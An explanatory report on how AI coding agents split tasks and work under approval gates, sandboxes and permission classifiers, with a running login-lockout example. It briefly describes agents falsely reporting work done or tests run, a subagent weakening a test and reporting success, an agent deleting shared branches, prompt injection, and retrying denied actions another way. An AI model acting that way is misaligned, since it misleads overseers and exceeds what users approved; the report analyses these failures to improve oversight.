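# AI coding agents that plan subtasks and write code under human approval: how they are designed and how they fail

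## How a coding agent works and where a person approves

A coding agent is a language model together with a program, called the *harness*, that runs the model in a loop and lets it read a software project's files, change them and run commands. A person types a request in ordinary language, such as "fix the failing tests", and the agent works through the steps by itself, stopping at certain points so that someone can approve what it is about to do or what it has written. Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and GitHub's Copilot cloud agent are widely used examples. Product names tend to make the model and the harness hard to tell apart. Anthropic, for example, defines Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

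### From text to action

A language model takes in text and produces text. Software first converts the input into tokens, which are integers that index into the model's vocabulary. The model then generates new tokens one after another, and software converts those back into text (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). Nothing in this process can open a file or start a program; as Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it, "The model never runs anything on its own."

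What the model can produce is a request in a fixed format. Along with the user's message, the harness sends it a list of tools, giving for each one a name, a description and the arguments it takes. The model can then answer with a *tool call*, a structured piece of text that names one of those tools and fills in the arguments. A call to run the login tests of a web application might look like this in JSON, a common text format for structured data:

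```json
{
  "type": "function_call",
  "call_id": "call_17",
  "name": "shell",
  "arguments": {
    "command": "pytest tests/test_login.py"
  }
}
```

The harness reads the request, checks that its permission settings allow it, and passes the command to the operating system, which runs the tests. It then collects the command's output (for example, "2 failed, 14 passed"), labels it with the request's `call_id` so that the model can match the two, and sends it back with the conversation so far. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same exchange for any application that gives a model tools, including a toy example that fetches horoscopes. The model then either makes another tool call, which repeats the cycle, or writes a plain message, which ends it.

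This design has three consequences. First, permission checks have an obvious place between the request and its execution, because nothing changes on the disk until the harness acts. Second, the agent can report that work is finished when it isn't. The loop stops when the model produces a message without a tool call, such as Bolin's example, "I added the architecture.md you asked for", and no part of the basic loop checks whether that message is true. Third, the agent's memory is whatever text the harness sends. A model can take in only so much at once (its *context window*), so during long work the harness replaces the older conversation with a summary. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation can disappear at that point. A developer who typed "don't touch the payment code" three hours ago may be relying on an instruction that the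 model no longer receives.

Harnesses differ more in their control structure than in their tools. In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that seven use the simple cycle above as their main control structure, while others follow a fixed sequence of stages or search through several candidate solutions. Every agent that lets the model choose its own actions can read, search, edit and execute code. The harness also affects how well the agent performs. UT Austin's course slides *Coding agent fundamentals* report that the software company LangChain raised an agent's score on a benchmark of 89 terminal tasks from 52.8 to 66.5 by changing only the harness. A reliability figure given for a model therefore usually applies to that model in one particular harness.

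*TraceLab* (2026), a study of the computing load that coding agents create, divides the work into *sessions*. Each session contains one or more user *requests*, and each request takes several *steps*, where a step is one run of the model plus its tool calls. Many other sources count "turns" instead, but they define the word differently. Bolin uses it for everything from the user's message to the final answer. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* uses it for a single round trip to the tools, so one request can take dozens of turns.

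### A small request from start to finish

Suppose a developer runs a web application and asks an agent to lock an account for 15 minutes after five failed login attempts. This example involves a few common software terms. *Tests* are short programs that run the application's code on known inputs and check whether the results are as expected. *Version control*, usually done with a program called Git, records successive versions of the project so that developers can work on a separate line of changes (a *branch*) and return to earlier versions. A *pull request* is a proposal to add a branch's changes to the main version of the project, and it shows them line by line, as a *diff*, for other people to review. *Merging* adds the changes to the main version.

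The work might go like this, with the possible approvals in italics.

1. The agent searches the project for the code that checks passwords and opens two files, the login function and its tests. *Harnesses commonly let reading pass without a question, though Claude Code needs permission for files outside the project folder.*
2. It writes a plan of five subtasks: add a failure count and a lock time to the user table in the database; make the login function refuse locked accounts; write tests for the new rule; run all the tests; open a pull request. Codex has a dedicated tool for keeping such a list. *The developer may have to accept or change the plan before any editing starts.*
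3. It edits the database definition, then the login function. *Each edit may need approval.*
4. It adds three tests and issues a command that rebuilds the test database and runs everything. *The new tests are an edit, and the command is a separate action; each may need approval.* One test fails. A user who mistypes the password four times, gets in, and mistypes once more the next day finds the account locked, because the login function never sets the count back to zero.
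5. The agent adds the missing line and runs the tests again. All of them pass. *The edit and the command may each need approval, unless the developer chose earlier to allow that kind of action without asking.*
6. It records the changes in version control, sends the branch to GitHub and opens the pull request with a short description. *Sending anything off the machine may need approval.*
7. A colleague reads the diff, asks for changes or accepts it, and merges. *This is the last approval, and the only one that concerns the finished code.*

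On the strictest settings, the agent stops about nine times for perhaps forty lines of code. Few people work that way now. Current versions of Claude Code start interactive terminal sessions in a mode that, according to Anthropic, uses a classifier (a model that judges each action) to review most actions in the background and block risky ones instead of asking the user. In the login example, the developer might then get no questions between typing the request and seeing the pull request.

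Refusing a tool call stops only that call. When a person or a rule denies one, the model receives a rejection message instead of the tool's output. According to Anthropic, it then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. A different approach may still lead to the same result, so the next request needs judging too.

### Approving actions and approving code

The approvals in steps 3 to 6 are mostly *action approval*, in which a person decides whether the agent may run a particular command on a particular machine at that moment. The colleague in step 7 does *code review*, which decides whether the change should become part of the program and can neither replace action approval nor be replaced by it.

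The command in step 4 rebuilds the test database. If the developer's settings file points at the live database, the command deletes every customer's account. The pull request would still contain forty correct lines and no sign of the deletion, so a careful reviewer could reasonably approve it. The harness often cannot undo damage that code review misses. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it so that the user can go back, but Anthropic notes that there is no such copy for actions on remote systems such as databases and deployments.

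An agent can also leave a security flaw without running a dangerous command. Suppose the company has a phone app that logs users in through its own password check in another part of the code, and the agent's search in step 1 missed it. An attacker can still guess passwords without limit through the app. All the tests pass, because the agent wrote them for the web form. Every file read, edit and test run was harmless, so someone who carefully reviewed each action would have had no reason to object. To catch the flaw, a reviewer has to know about the second login or think to ask whether one exists.

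Approving the plan settles neither matter, because the person agrees only that the change is worth making and that the approach sounds right. UT Austin's slides put one checkpoint before the edits and another before acceptance. According to the slides, both can fail, because people skim the plan when it reads confidently and later accept the result because they liked the plan. The slides recommend deciding which evidence will count before there is a diff to review. For the login limit, that might mean listing every way into the application and requiring a test for each.

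Teams can stop approving the commands an agent runs and still review the code it submits, or the reverse. An agent on an isolated machine may run any command while two engineers read everything it submits, while a developer working alone may answer permission questions all day and never open the diff. "Nobody reviewed it" can describe either arrangement, even though they expose people to different accidents.

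### What agents do, and how long they run alone

The largest published breakdown of tasks comes from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Writing, fixing, testing and orchestrating code made up about 56% of sessions. Operating software (deploying, configuring and monitoring it) made up 17%, planning and exploring 14%, and data analysis or prose 13%. Operating software had grown to 21% of sessions by April, which matters for action approval because deployments take effect outside the developer's machine. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each prompt led to around 10 actions on average, and occasionally more than 100.

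GitHub's cloud agent works less closely with the user. A developer can assign it an *issue*, which is a written bug report or feature request. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) describes how the agent then opens a pull request and works there. A comment that mentions @copilot starts another session. *AgentLogs* (2026) is a collection of these sessions up to September 2026. Comments and reviews with such requests started about 42% of the sessions, assigned issues started 18%, and failed automated checks or alerts started roughly 2%.

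Requests are also getting bigger. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, used an automated classifier to estimate how long an experienced person would need for the tasks that individual Codex users set. In December 2025, 2.1% of users made at least one request estimated at eight hours or more of human work. By May 2026, the share was 25.6%. The sample covered only 0.1% of individual accounts, all of which had allowed OpenAI to train on their data, but this is unlikely to explain a twelvefold rise.

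How long agents work alone is harder to pin down because the published figures time different things. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's figures for the time between Claude Code starting work and stopping. The median was about 45 seconds, and by January 2026 the longest one in a thousand of these stretches lasted more than 45 minutes. Anthropic calls this an imperfect measure of autonomy, since a faster model or several subagents (separate runs that each take a piece of the work) shorten the stretch without any more human involvement. For whole sessions, *87% Agent, 13% Human* (2026), a summary of data on 13.5 million GitHub Copilot sessions, gives a median of 4.2 minutes, a mean of 62.6 minutes, and nearly three hours at the 90th percentile. Those sessions include the person's replies, about three in the median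 case. At OpenAI, Johnston and colleagues found that the median employee had Codex running for 2.5 hours on one day in June 2026, while employees at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of agent work per day, which is possible only with several agents at once.

Most runs are short, but a minority are very long. Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, logged one long run that produced 11 features for a phone app in 14.6 hours overnight. In the procedure Blahunka describes, AI agents did the plan approval, code review and merging. One agent acted as manager, approving each plan and merging each change after two others had reviewed it.

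### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have used several methods to study whether such arrangements are safe. Theory can show what follows if each subtask fails with some fixed probability, or if a reviewer's attention declines at a given rate, but it can't show that real agents or reviewers meet such assumptions. Controlled experiments give better evidence about causes because the researcher changes one thing and measures the result, often with tests that the agent never sees. However, their tasks tend to be small and tidy, and their results can mislead when the model and harness vary together. Rombaut makes this criticism of earlier studies that gave different agents different models.

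Usage records show what people do at a larger scale than any experiment, but they rarely show what came of the work. Anthropic studied 400,000 sessions but could not tell whether anyone later used the code or threw it away. It also left out runs without a user present and relied on a model to interpret the transcripts. Surveys add people's reasons, though what people report often differs from what they do. Public code repositories show some outcomes, including who reviewed a pull request, whether anyone merged it, and what broke afterwards. These include only public work, and *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* covers only Copilot's cloud agent because most other agents leave no public log of their actions. Case reports of accidents and large projects supply detail that the other sources lack, often command by command. One report is enough to establish that a failure can happen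 and how, but even many reports can't show how often it happens, because people don't report uneventful runs.

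## How published designs split a request into subtasks

In the login example, the agent listed five subtasks before it edited anything. Designs differ in who writes the list, where it is stored, and what happens when a subtask goes wrong. Source code and product documentation describe these mechanisms in detail, but only experiments can show whether splitting the work produces better software.

### The task loops of 2023

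In March 2023 Yohei Nakajima, a partner at a small venture capital firm, published BabyAGI, a short Python script that gave an OpenAI model an objective and let it manage its own to-do list. Nakajima had copied a personal routine, as Fast Company Middle East reports: start the day with the first thing on the list, add tasks as they come up, and reorder the rest at night. The script used three prompts, which LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide* reproduces in code. One carried out a task, another created new tasks, and the third put the list in order. A database kept earlier results so that later tasks could draw on them, as Belcic and Stryker explain in *What is BabyAGI?* In simplified form, the loop was:

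```
tasks = ["Make a to-do list"]
repeat forever:
    task    = take the first item off tasks
    context = look up related results from earlier tasks
    result  = model("Do this task", objective, context, task)
    store(result)
    tasks  += model("Create new tasks", objective, task, result, tasks)
    tasks   = model("Reorder this list", objective, tasks)
```

Such agents often repeated work without making progress, and the loop helps explain why. No line of code compares the results with the objective, so the program cannot detect success and stop. Each pass removes one task and adds however many the model proposes; if that number averages one or more, the list never empties. The prompt for new tasks includes an instruction to avoid overlap with unfinished tasks but no list of finished ones, so a task can return soon after leaving the list.

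Most BabyAGI tasks changed nothing outside the program. The agent usually "did" a task by writing text about it, and LangChain described it as able to "generate and pretend to execute tasks". Given the login request, it might write a paragraph about lockout policies, propose more research on them, and then write much the same paragraph again, with no failing test to interrupt it. According to E2B's directory of agents, Nakajima later wrote a version that created the task list once and then worked through it. That version also recorded which tasks depended on which, so that it could give each task the results it needed.

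Auto-GPT, which Toran Bruce Richards released in the same weeks, could search the web, write files and run code. At each step, GPT-4 had to return its reasoning, a short plan, a criticism of its own behaviour and one command, all in JSON. The user had to approve each command unless they had turned approval off. The model wrote a new plan at each step, and the program did not require it to follow the previous one. Auto-GPT, too, became known for repeating steps.

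Both programs predate function calling, so Auto-GPT had to request correctly formatted commands in its prompt, with no guarantee of getting them. In June 2023, OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) announced function calling, which uses models trained to write tool calls in the right format. It also advised developers to ask users for confirmation before actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. Function calling made individual actions more dependable, but it did not specify how an agent should choose and track its subtasks.

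### A plan that the model keeps through a tool

Four designs are in use in 2026, and products often combine them.

| Design | Who makes the split | What passes between subtasks | Record of completion | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan tool | The model, as it works | The conversation so far | The model changes an item's status | The model tries again or rewrites the plan |
| Fixed stages | A programmer, in advance | Files or other saved output | The program moves on | The program retries, repairs or stops |
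| Specification and task list | A model drafts, a person corrects | Documents on disk | A ticked box in the task file | The agent repairs or stops; a person may revise the documents |
| Lead agent and subagents | The lead agent | A prompt one way, a report the other | The report, or a shared task list | The lead agent decides what to do next |

The first design, used in Codex, adds very little to the basic loop. The model calls a tool named `update_plan` with a list of steps, each marked as pending, in progress or completed. The harness displays the list to the user and returns a short confirmation to the model. The model does all the planning, and the tool helps because the call stays in the conversation, where the model can see its latest list when it chooses the next action.

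In the login example, the model would mark the database change as completed and the edit to the login function as in progress. If a test failed because the failure count never went back to zero, the model could add a sixth item to fix that. It could also mark "run all the tests" as completed without having run them, since the harness only stores the status the model supplies.

The list doesn't bind the model to an order of work either. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write plans, then gave each plan to an ordinary agent loop as text. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from GitHub projects, the models carried out all the checkable steps in the declared order in 12% to 25% of runs, depending on the model. Longer plans generally fared worse. The measure allowed extra actions between steps but counted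 a sensible change of plan as a departure. The models were also some way below the strongest of 2026, and they had no tool for updating the list. These percentages therefore probably don't carry over to Codex, but they do show that a plan does little to hold a model to its order when it is only text in the conversation.

### What a long history loses

Harnesses differ in how they shorten a conversation that has outgrown the context window. Rombaut found seven approaches among the 13 open-source agents. Mini-swe-agent, a deliberately minimal harness, does nothing and crashes when the history no longer fits. SWE-agent keeps the first and the most recent tool outputs and drops those in between. Aider, OpenHands, Codex, OpenCode and Google's Gemini CLI have a model write a summary once the history reaches a set length. OpenCode first replaces tool output older than the latest 40,000 tokens with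 short markers, and summarises only if that isn't enough.

Dropping old tool output is fairly safe, because the agent can usually read a file again. Losing an instruction is worse. If the developer's first message was "add the login limit, and don't touch the payment code", the second half could disappear like this:

1. After two hours of work the history reaches the limit, and the harness asks a model to summarise it.
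2. The model writes a page about the login work, with the changed files and the failing tests. Nothing so far has involved payments, so the warning looks like a stray detail and the model leaves it out.
3. The harness continues with the summary in place of the old messages.
4. A test fails in a function that the login and payment code share. The agent edits the function, because nothing in the text it now receives forbids this.

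Of the 13, only Gemini CLI checks whether a summary has lost critical information, by running the model again after each one. That may well recover a file name or an error message, but a model that has just treated a rule as irrelevant could easily do so again. OpenHands keeps the full record of events as well as the shortened version, which lets a person reconstruct what happened but doesn't return the lost instruction to the model.

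Storing instructions outside the conversation protects them better. Codex restores its initial context when it shortens a conversation's history. Cline, an agent that runs inside a code editor, lets the model save rules to files that later sessions load automatically, and Gemini CLI does the same. If the developer had put the payment rule in such a file, the rule would not have depended on a summary.

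### Stages that ordinary code runs

Agentless, a research system, has no conversation to shorten because each model call starts afresh. It runs ten scripts in a fixed order. The early ones use a model to narrow the search from files to classes and functions, and then to lines. Later ones generate 20 possible fixes by default and choose one by majority vote. The scripts pass their results along in files, so an interrupted run can resume where it stopped. The weakness is that no stage can send work back to an earlier one. If the first stage picks the wrong files, the later model calls don't receive the right ones, so generating 20 possible fixes won't help.

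Prometheus, another system in Rombaut's sample, allows limited backtracking. Its code defines which stage may follow which, including loops back for another attempt, and caps the number of steps so the loops end. Each stage gets only the tools it needs. For example, the stage that verifies a fix can run commands but has no editing tool. Before a retry, Prometheus clears the relevant messages so the next attempt doesn't include the whole record of the last one.

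A design can also run a commercial agent inside fixed stages. In *GenAI-based development platform* (2026), the software architect Chris Richardson describes i2code, a Python program that works through a written plan and calls Claude Code for the parts that need a language model. Richardson had found that an agent told to implement the entire plan would sometimes "simply stop partway through". The issue remains with newer models. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, the guide to a model from November 2026, includes advice for when "A turn ends before the work is done".

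i2code keeps control of the loop. Before each task, it waits for the project's build server to compile and test the previous change. If that failed, it calls the agent to fix the problem. It then has the agent respond to any comments on the pull request, and only after that does it take the next task from the plan. The agent writes the code, marks the task as complete with a command that i2code provides, and records the change in version control.

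The agent thus marks its own work as done before the build server has tested it. A failed build is dealt with before the next task starts, but the build catches a mistake only if the tests cover it. Crash recovery is cruder. When i2code restarts, it first commits any unfinished changes and pushes them to the remote repository, so a reviewer may find a half-finished task there.

### Specifications turned into task lists

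A program like i2code needs a good plan before it starts. Kiro, a code editor from Amazon, and Spec Kit, an open-source set of templates from GitHub, make writing that plan a separate phase. Kiro turns a request into separate documents for the requirements, the technical design and the tasks. Spec Kit has separate commands for writing a specification, planning the implementation, producing a task list and carrying it out. In both, a model drafts the documents and the developer can correct them before any coding starts.

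SE-ML's *Plan-Driven Task Decomposition* gives a general template for such a list. For one part of the login request, a completed entry could look like this:

```
- [ ] Task 2: Refuse logins to locked accounts
  - Depends on: Task 1 (failure count and lock time)
  - Scope: login function, tests/test_login.py
  - Context needed: lock for 15 minutes after five failures
  - Verification: pytest tests/test_login.py
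```

The agent that takes on this task can start with a fresh history, because the entry contains what someone thought it would need. SE-ML recommends this over passing the full specification and the whole conversation into every step, where old and irrelevant details distract the agent from the task. The entry also limits the task's scope, which discourages the agent from adding features nobody requested.

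But a narrow entry can leave out something important. This one doesn't mention the company's phone app, which has a separate password check, so an agent could complete the task as written and leave the app's login unprotected. According to SE-ML, language models are good at proposing stages and likely dependencies but less reliable at judging whether the boundaries suit a particular project. A person who knows the software has to catch such omissions when reading the plan.

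A task usually counts as complete when the agent ticks its box. In its 2025 releases, Spec Kit told the agent to do this after each task and to halt if a task failed. If the failed task was one that could run in parallel with others, the agent was to continue with the rest and report the failure. Spec Kit gives these rules as instructions in a prompt, so unlike the fixed stages of i2code, they hold only as far as the model follows them. A list on disk is still there after the conversation is shortened, and a person can compare it with the code later.

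### A lead agent and its subagents

Handing subtasks to separate agents is another way to keep conversation histories short. Osmani's *The Code Agent Orchestra* gives two reasons for doing this: a single agent loses important details as its conversation grows, and an agent that works only on, say, the database tends to do that part better.

In Codex, the lead agent delegates subtasks by calling tools. It calls `spawn_agent` with a description of the subtask, and the harness starts a second model loop with its own history. Other tools let the lead agent send further messages, wait for the result and close the subagent when it has finished. The harness limits how many levels of subagents can be created. OpenCode offers a choice of specialist agents, each with its own permissions. Its planning agent can't use the editing tools on most files, but it can still change them by running shell commands.

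The lead saves space because it receives a short report instead of every file and log that the subagent went through, but it loses the chance to notice anything odd in those logs. For example, a subagent told to make the login tests pass might do so by weakening one of them. If it reports only that all tests pass, the lead has no reason to look further. Gemini CLI gives each subagent a deadline and, when it expires, one last turn to produce an answer, which may describe unfinished work. OpenHands handles delegation better in one respect, because it keeps the subagent's actions in the same event record as the lead's, where they can be inspected.

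Instructions can also get lost between the lead agent and a subagent, even when neither agent's history has overflowed its context window. The subagent may not receive the rule about the payment code unless the lead copies it into the subagent's prompt or the harness loads it from a file.

Some systems also let subagents communicate with one another. Claude Code's agent teams, which Osmani (2026) describes in *Claude Code Swarms*, have a lead and several teammates that coordinate while working in parallel. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) suggests keeping such relationships simple. It found that agents work together efficiently when they treat each other like tools, with a defined input and output, but struggle with long-lived peers and no clear hierarchy.

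### A thousand agents on one proof

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini used 16 agents to write a 100,000-line compiler. Anthropic later tried delegation on a much larger scale. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 agents to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step.

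Anthropic published a first version in September 2026, after a researcher and dozens of agents worked on it for 11 days. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. Prove2Me, a platform for this kind of mathematics, solved the problem with a shared graph that linked each statement to the smaller statements it depended on. Agents could query the graph to find which statements were ready to work on. Each proof had its own file, so the agents didn't interfere with each other's work.

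The November experiment replaced this specialised platform with general tools. People still made the first split, giving the team the theorem and 59 milestones towards it to prove. They also supplied a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 smaller results from the September proof. One lead agent had instructions to divide the problem and assign the parts to 999 helpers. Each agent worked in a sandbox on its own virtual machine, because earlier teams of about 100 agents sharing one machine had run out of memory, disk space or processing power in more than half of runs.

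The agents shared information through two stores. A database held tasks, notes and a log of finished work, and it handled simultaneous changes so that a thousand agents could write to it at once. The proofs went into a Git repository, where each agent had its own branch and asked to merge its work into the main one. A grader checked the work there. The harness also sent the lead 19 reminders of the remaining time, with encouragement to keep going.

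The team finished in 28.7 hours without a researcher directing it. It used a third as many output tokens as the September project, and its proof was a seventh as long. This shows that a lead agent and a shared database can be enough to coordinate a project of this size. It doesn't show that the simpler harness was better than Prove2Me, because the agents also ran a newer model and started with those 47 results.

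It was also an unusually favourable kind of project, because Lean will expose a gap in a proof even if someone has logged the task as finished in a database. Most software has no such check, since no grader has a complete statement of what the developer wanted.

### Which designs are common

Few agents outside Anthropic's experiments work on that scale. In nine of the 13 agents Rombaut examined, the model chooses its own tools and decides what to do next. In two others, fixed code sets the order of work, and Prometheus combines both approaches. In Aider, the user does much of the splitting, because the model has no tools of its own and may work only on the files the user selects.

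The simple loop and subagents go together more often than the simple counts suggest. The five agents that let the model start subagents explicitly are OpenCode, Gemini CLI, Codex, OpenHands and Cline, and all five use the simple loop as their main structure. They also have the most stars on GitHub, a rough sign of popularity. Each has 60,000 or more, while the agents with fixed stages have at most about 3,000. But Rombaut had to leave out Claude Code and other products without public source code, and one can't tell from source code how often people actually use subagents.

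Eleven of the 13 agents combine several control structures, most often to deal with failure. Aider, for example, runs the project's tests after an edit and sends any errors back to the model, up to a fixed number of times. Six of the nine agents in which the model controls the process keep repairing a single attempt like this. That works well for a typing mistake or a missing line, but less well when the agent misunderstood the request, because every repair builds on the same misunderstanding. SWE-agent can instead make several complete attempts, sometimes with different models, and have a reviewer model pick the best.

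## How approval gates are built

An *approval gate* is any point at which an agent's work stops until a person, or a program standing in for one, allows it to go on. What a gate has to catch depends on why an agent might do harm. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) lists four reasons:

1. The agent is overeager. It understands the goal but takes a step that the user would not have approved. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked for a clean-up of old branches, and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server. The user may have meant only the local copies.
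2. The agent makes an honest mistake about how far an action reaches, for example by taking a shared resource for a test copy.
3. The agent follows instructions that an attacker has planted in a file, a web page or a tool's output. This is called *prompt injection*.
4. The model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues a goal of its own.

Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not see misaligned agents in practice, though it tests each new model for misalignment. Overeager agents are hard to catch because their reasoning is not hostile and their harmful commands look like ordinary problem-solving.

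Six kinds of gate are in common use, and most products combine several.

| Gate | What the approver sees | What an approval allows | When | If the approval was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | A command, or the lines an edit would change | One action | Just before the action | The harness can often restore edited files, but not a remote database or data sent elsewhere |
| Allow rule | A pattern, or a "don't ask again" option | Every later action that matches | Before those actions exist | Deleting the rule only stops new matches |
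| Sandbox | Lists of folders and network addresses | Anything within those limits | Usually before the session | Tighter limits protect only what the agent hasn't yet touched |
| Plan approval | A written plan | A start on the edits | After the agent has explored the project | Correction is cheap before the first edit; later, someone has to undo work |
| Permission classifier | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls (the approver is a model) | One action | Just before the action | The same as for a permission prompt |
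| Pull request review | The changed lines and a description | Adding the code to the main version | After the work | Git can remove the code, but not reverse what it did while it was live |

### Prompts and allow rules

In Claude Code's Manual mode, the harness stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 agent products and found that products use their most informative approval displays, such as diffs, for file edits and whole plans. Users most often have to approve commands, which usually appear as a single line of raw text with no explanation of the risk.

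Even a harmless command can be hard to read. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a prompt that Codex showed after a user asked it to replace one word in a file. The prompt displayed a small script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and then searched the file for both words. It also included an option to stop asking about that editing command in future.

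Accepting such an offer creates an *allow rule*, a stored setting that lets matching actions run without another question. The user therefore approves future actions after seeing only the current one. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizeable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with `python`, which amounts to approving any Python program. As rules accumulate, each "always allow" widens what the agent may do. Wang and colleagues call this *scope creep* and found only two products that supported narrowing those permissions again.

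Claude Code also has ask rules, which force a prompt for matching actions, and deny rules, which block them in every permission mode.

An approval prompt may also appear when nobody is there to answer it. For commands that would delete something as large as the user's home directory, Claude Code's auto mode shows a prompt in the terminal with a two-minute countdown and refuses the command if nobody responds. After three unanswered prompts, it refuses further such commands immediately until the user sends a new message. An overnight run can therefore continue without carrying out a deletion that nobody approved.

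### Why the text of a command doesn't reveal its effect

Harnesses decide which commands need human approval partly by matching their text against a list of patterns. Zhong and colleagues point out that such a filter classifies a command by its wording, but the harm comes from its effect, and wording is a poor guide to effect. Differently worded commands can have the same effect, and the effect of a single command can vary from one run to the next.

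The test command in the login example is an example of this. It is routine or disastrous depending on which database is named in the settings. Its text, `pytest tests/test_login.py`, gives only a program and a file. It leaves out the settings, the current contents of the test file and any other code that the file loads. Adding patterns to the filter can't fix this, because the missing information is elsewhere on the machine. A person who reads only the command lacks the same information.

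A harness can look up some of the missing facts. Before a command that would discard uncommitted work, Claude Code itself runs `git status` to check whether there is any, and passes the result to its classifier. A harness can also block a command when a fact is missing. By default, auto mode blocks a forced deletion of a folder whose name is a variable that nothing in the conversation defines. Zhong and colleagues propose moving the check into the file system, which would hold changes back until the user accepts them.

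### Sandboxes

A *sandbox* limits what a command can do. The operating system enforces the limits, so a command that tries to write outside the permitted folders fails, however it is worded. The user approves the limits once instead of judging each action.

Codex builds its other gates around this boundary. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, by default the agent can read files, make edits and run commands in the project folder without asking, with network access off. It asks before editing files elsewhere or using the network. Some parts of the project stay read-only, including Codex's own settings and the `.git` folder, which stores the project's history. If a folder isn't under version control, Codex recommends starting in read-only mode, because there would be no earlier version to restore. In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, Trębacz and colleagues show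 9,280 of 10,000 actions staying inside the sandbox and 720 reaching its boundary.

The cloud version of Codex also separates the work into two phases. The setup phase can use the network and any passwords or keys needed to install software. The harness removes those secrets before the agent phase starts, and the agent works offline unless the user has enabled network access.

According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, Claude Code's sandbox applies only to shell commands and the processes they start, while the agent's own file tools and connected external services run outside it. Sandboxed commands still need the usual permissions unless the user chooses a setting that approves them automatically.

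Sandboxes can block too much and protect too little, and fixing one problem tends to worsen the other. Legitimate work often needs something outside the boundary, and Zhong and colleagues found reports of sandboxes blocking test suites and builds. Many harnesses respond by offering to rerun the failed command without the sandbox, so the user is back to answering permission prompts. Repeated offers lead some users to switch the sandbox off. Everything inside the boundary also remains exposed, because an agent that can write to a project can ruin it.

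### Six harnesses compared

Zhong and colleagues compared the default guards of six widely used harnesses. The table's two middle columns apply to the agent's built-in file tools. Shell commands go through the filter and the sandbox instead.

| Harness | Files in the project | Files elsewhere | Default rules for shell commands | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks before writing | Asks | About 150 | Optional |
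| Codex CLI | Allows | Asks before reading, refuses writing | 120 | On, with an offer to rerun outside it |
| OpenCode | Allows | Asks | 10 | None |
| Gemini CLI | Asks before writing | Refuses | 75 | Optional |
| Cursor | Allows | Allows | None | On, with an offer to rerun outside it |
| VS Code Copilot | Asks before writing | Refuses | 122 | Optional |

No two of these agents have the same defaults. Codex and Cursor edit project files without asking and rely on a sandbox for commands. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot ask before each edit but leave the sandbox off unless the user enables it. OpenCode edits project files without asking and has no sandbox. When an agent is said to have worked under human approval, readers can therefore tell little about what a person approved unless they also know the product and its settings.

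Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions, as an option in Claude Code in March 2026. It became the default for Pro, Max and Team subscribers on 14 August, according to *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (Vonk, 2026). Anthropic says that by late November it was the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on nearly every kind of account. In these sessions Claude Code no longer asks before ordinary edits to project files, so its entry in the table describes Manual mode. When a script starts a run with no user present, the default is Manual mode, and the harness refuses any call that would need a user's approval.

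Codex still relies mainly on its sandbox, which OpenAI has tightened. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) describes releases up to August that fixed cases where the sandbox on Linux and Windows allowed access to forbidden paths. OpenAI also removed a shortcut for running without prompts and retired the `untrusted` policy, under which Codex asked for approval before running any command outside a short trusted list.

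### Approving a whole plan

Claude Code's plan mode lets the agent read files and run commands to explore the project, but normally blocks edits until the user approves a written plan. The user can change the plan in a text editor, send it back with comments, or accept it. A user who accepts the plan then chooses between auto mode and approving each edit by hand.

The person is thus deciding both whether the approach is right and how closely anyone will watch the agent carry it out. A plan describes what the agent intends to build, but usually gives little detail about which commands it will run or which database they will reach. The agent may also depart from the plan, as the experiment by Oota and colleagues showed for plans given as text. Someone who has just read a sensible plan may still feel comfortable choosing auto mode.

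Because this review comes early, a person who notices that the plan leaves out the phone app's separate login can fix the problem with one sentence. Devin, another commercial agent, has checkpoints at the plan and the pull request, so the user makes two larger decisions instead of many small ones.

### Auto mode: a classifier in place of the user

Before auto mode, Claude Code users who were tired of prompts could set up a sandbox, which takes configuring, or switch off permission checks altogether. Auto mode has a second model, the *permission classifier*, decide about individual actions in the user's place. The harness handles each action in a fixed order:

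1. It applies the user's own rules. A matching allow or deny rule normally settles the matter, and an ask rule sends the action to the user.
2. It lets through actions that only read, and edits to files in the project folder.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project and requests to start a subagent.

Changes to Git's records or the agent's own configuration go to the classifier even if an allow rule matches, because these files are sensitive. Auto mode also suspends the broadest allow rules, such as those for all shell commands or any Python program, because they would let the commands that can do the most damage bypass the classifier. It restores these rules when the user leaves the mode. Narrow rules, such as one for a specific test command, stay in force.

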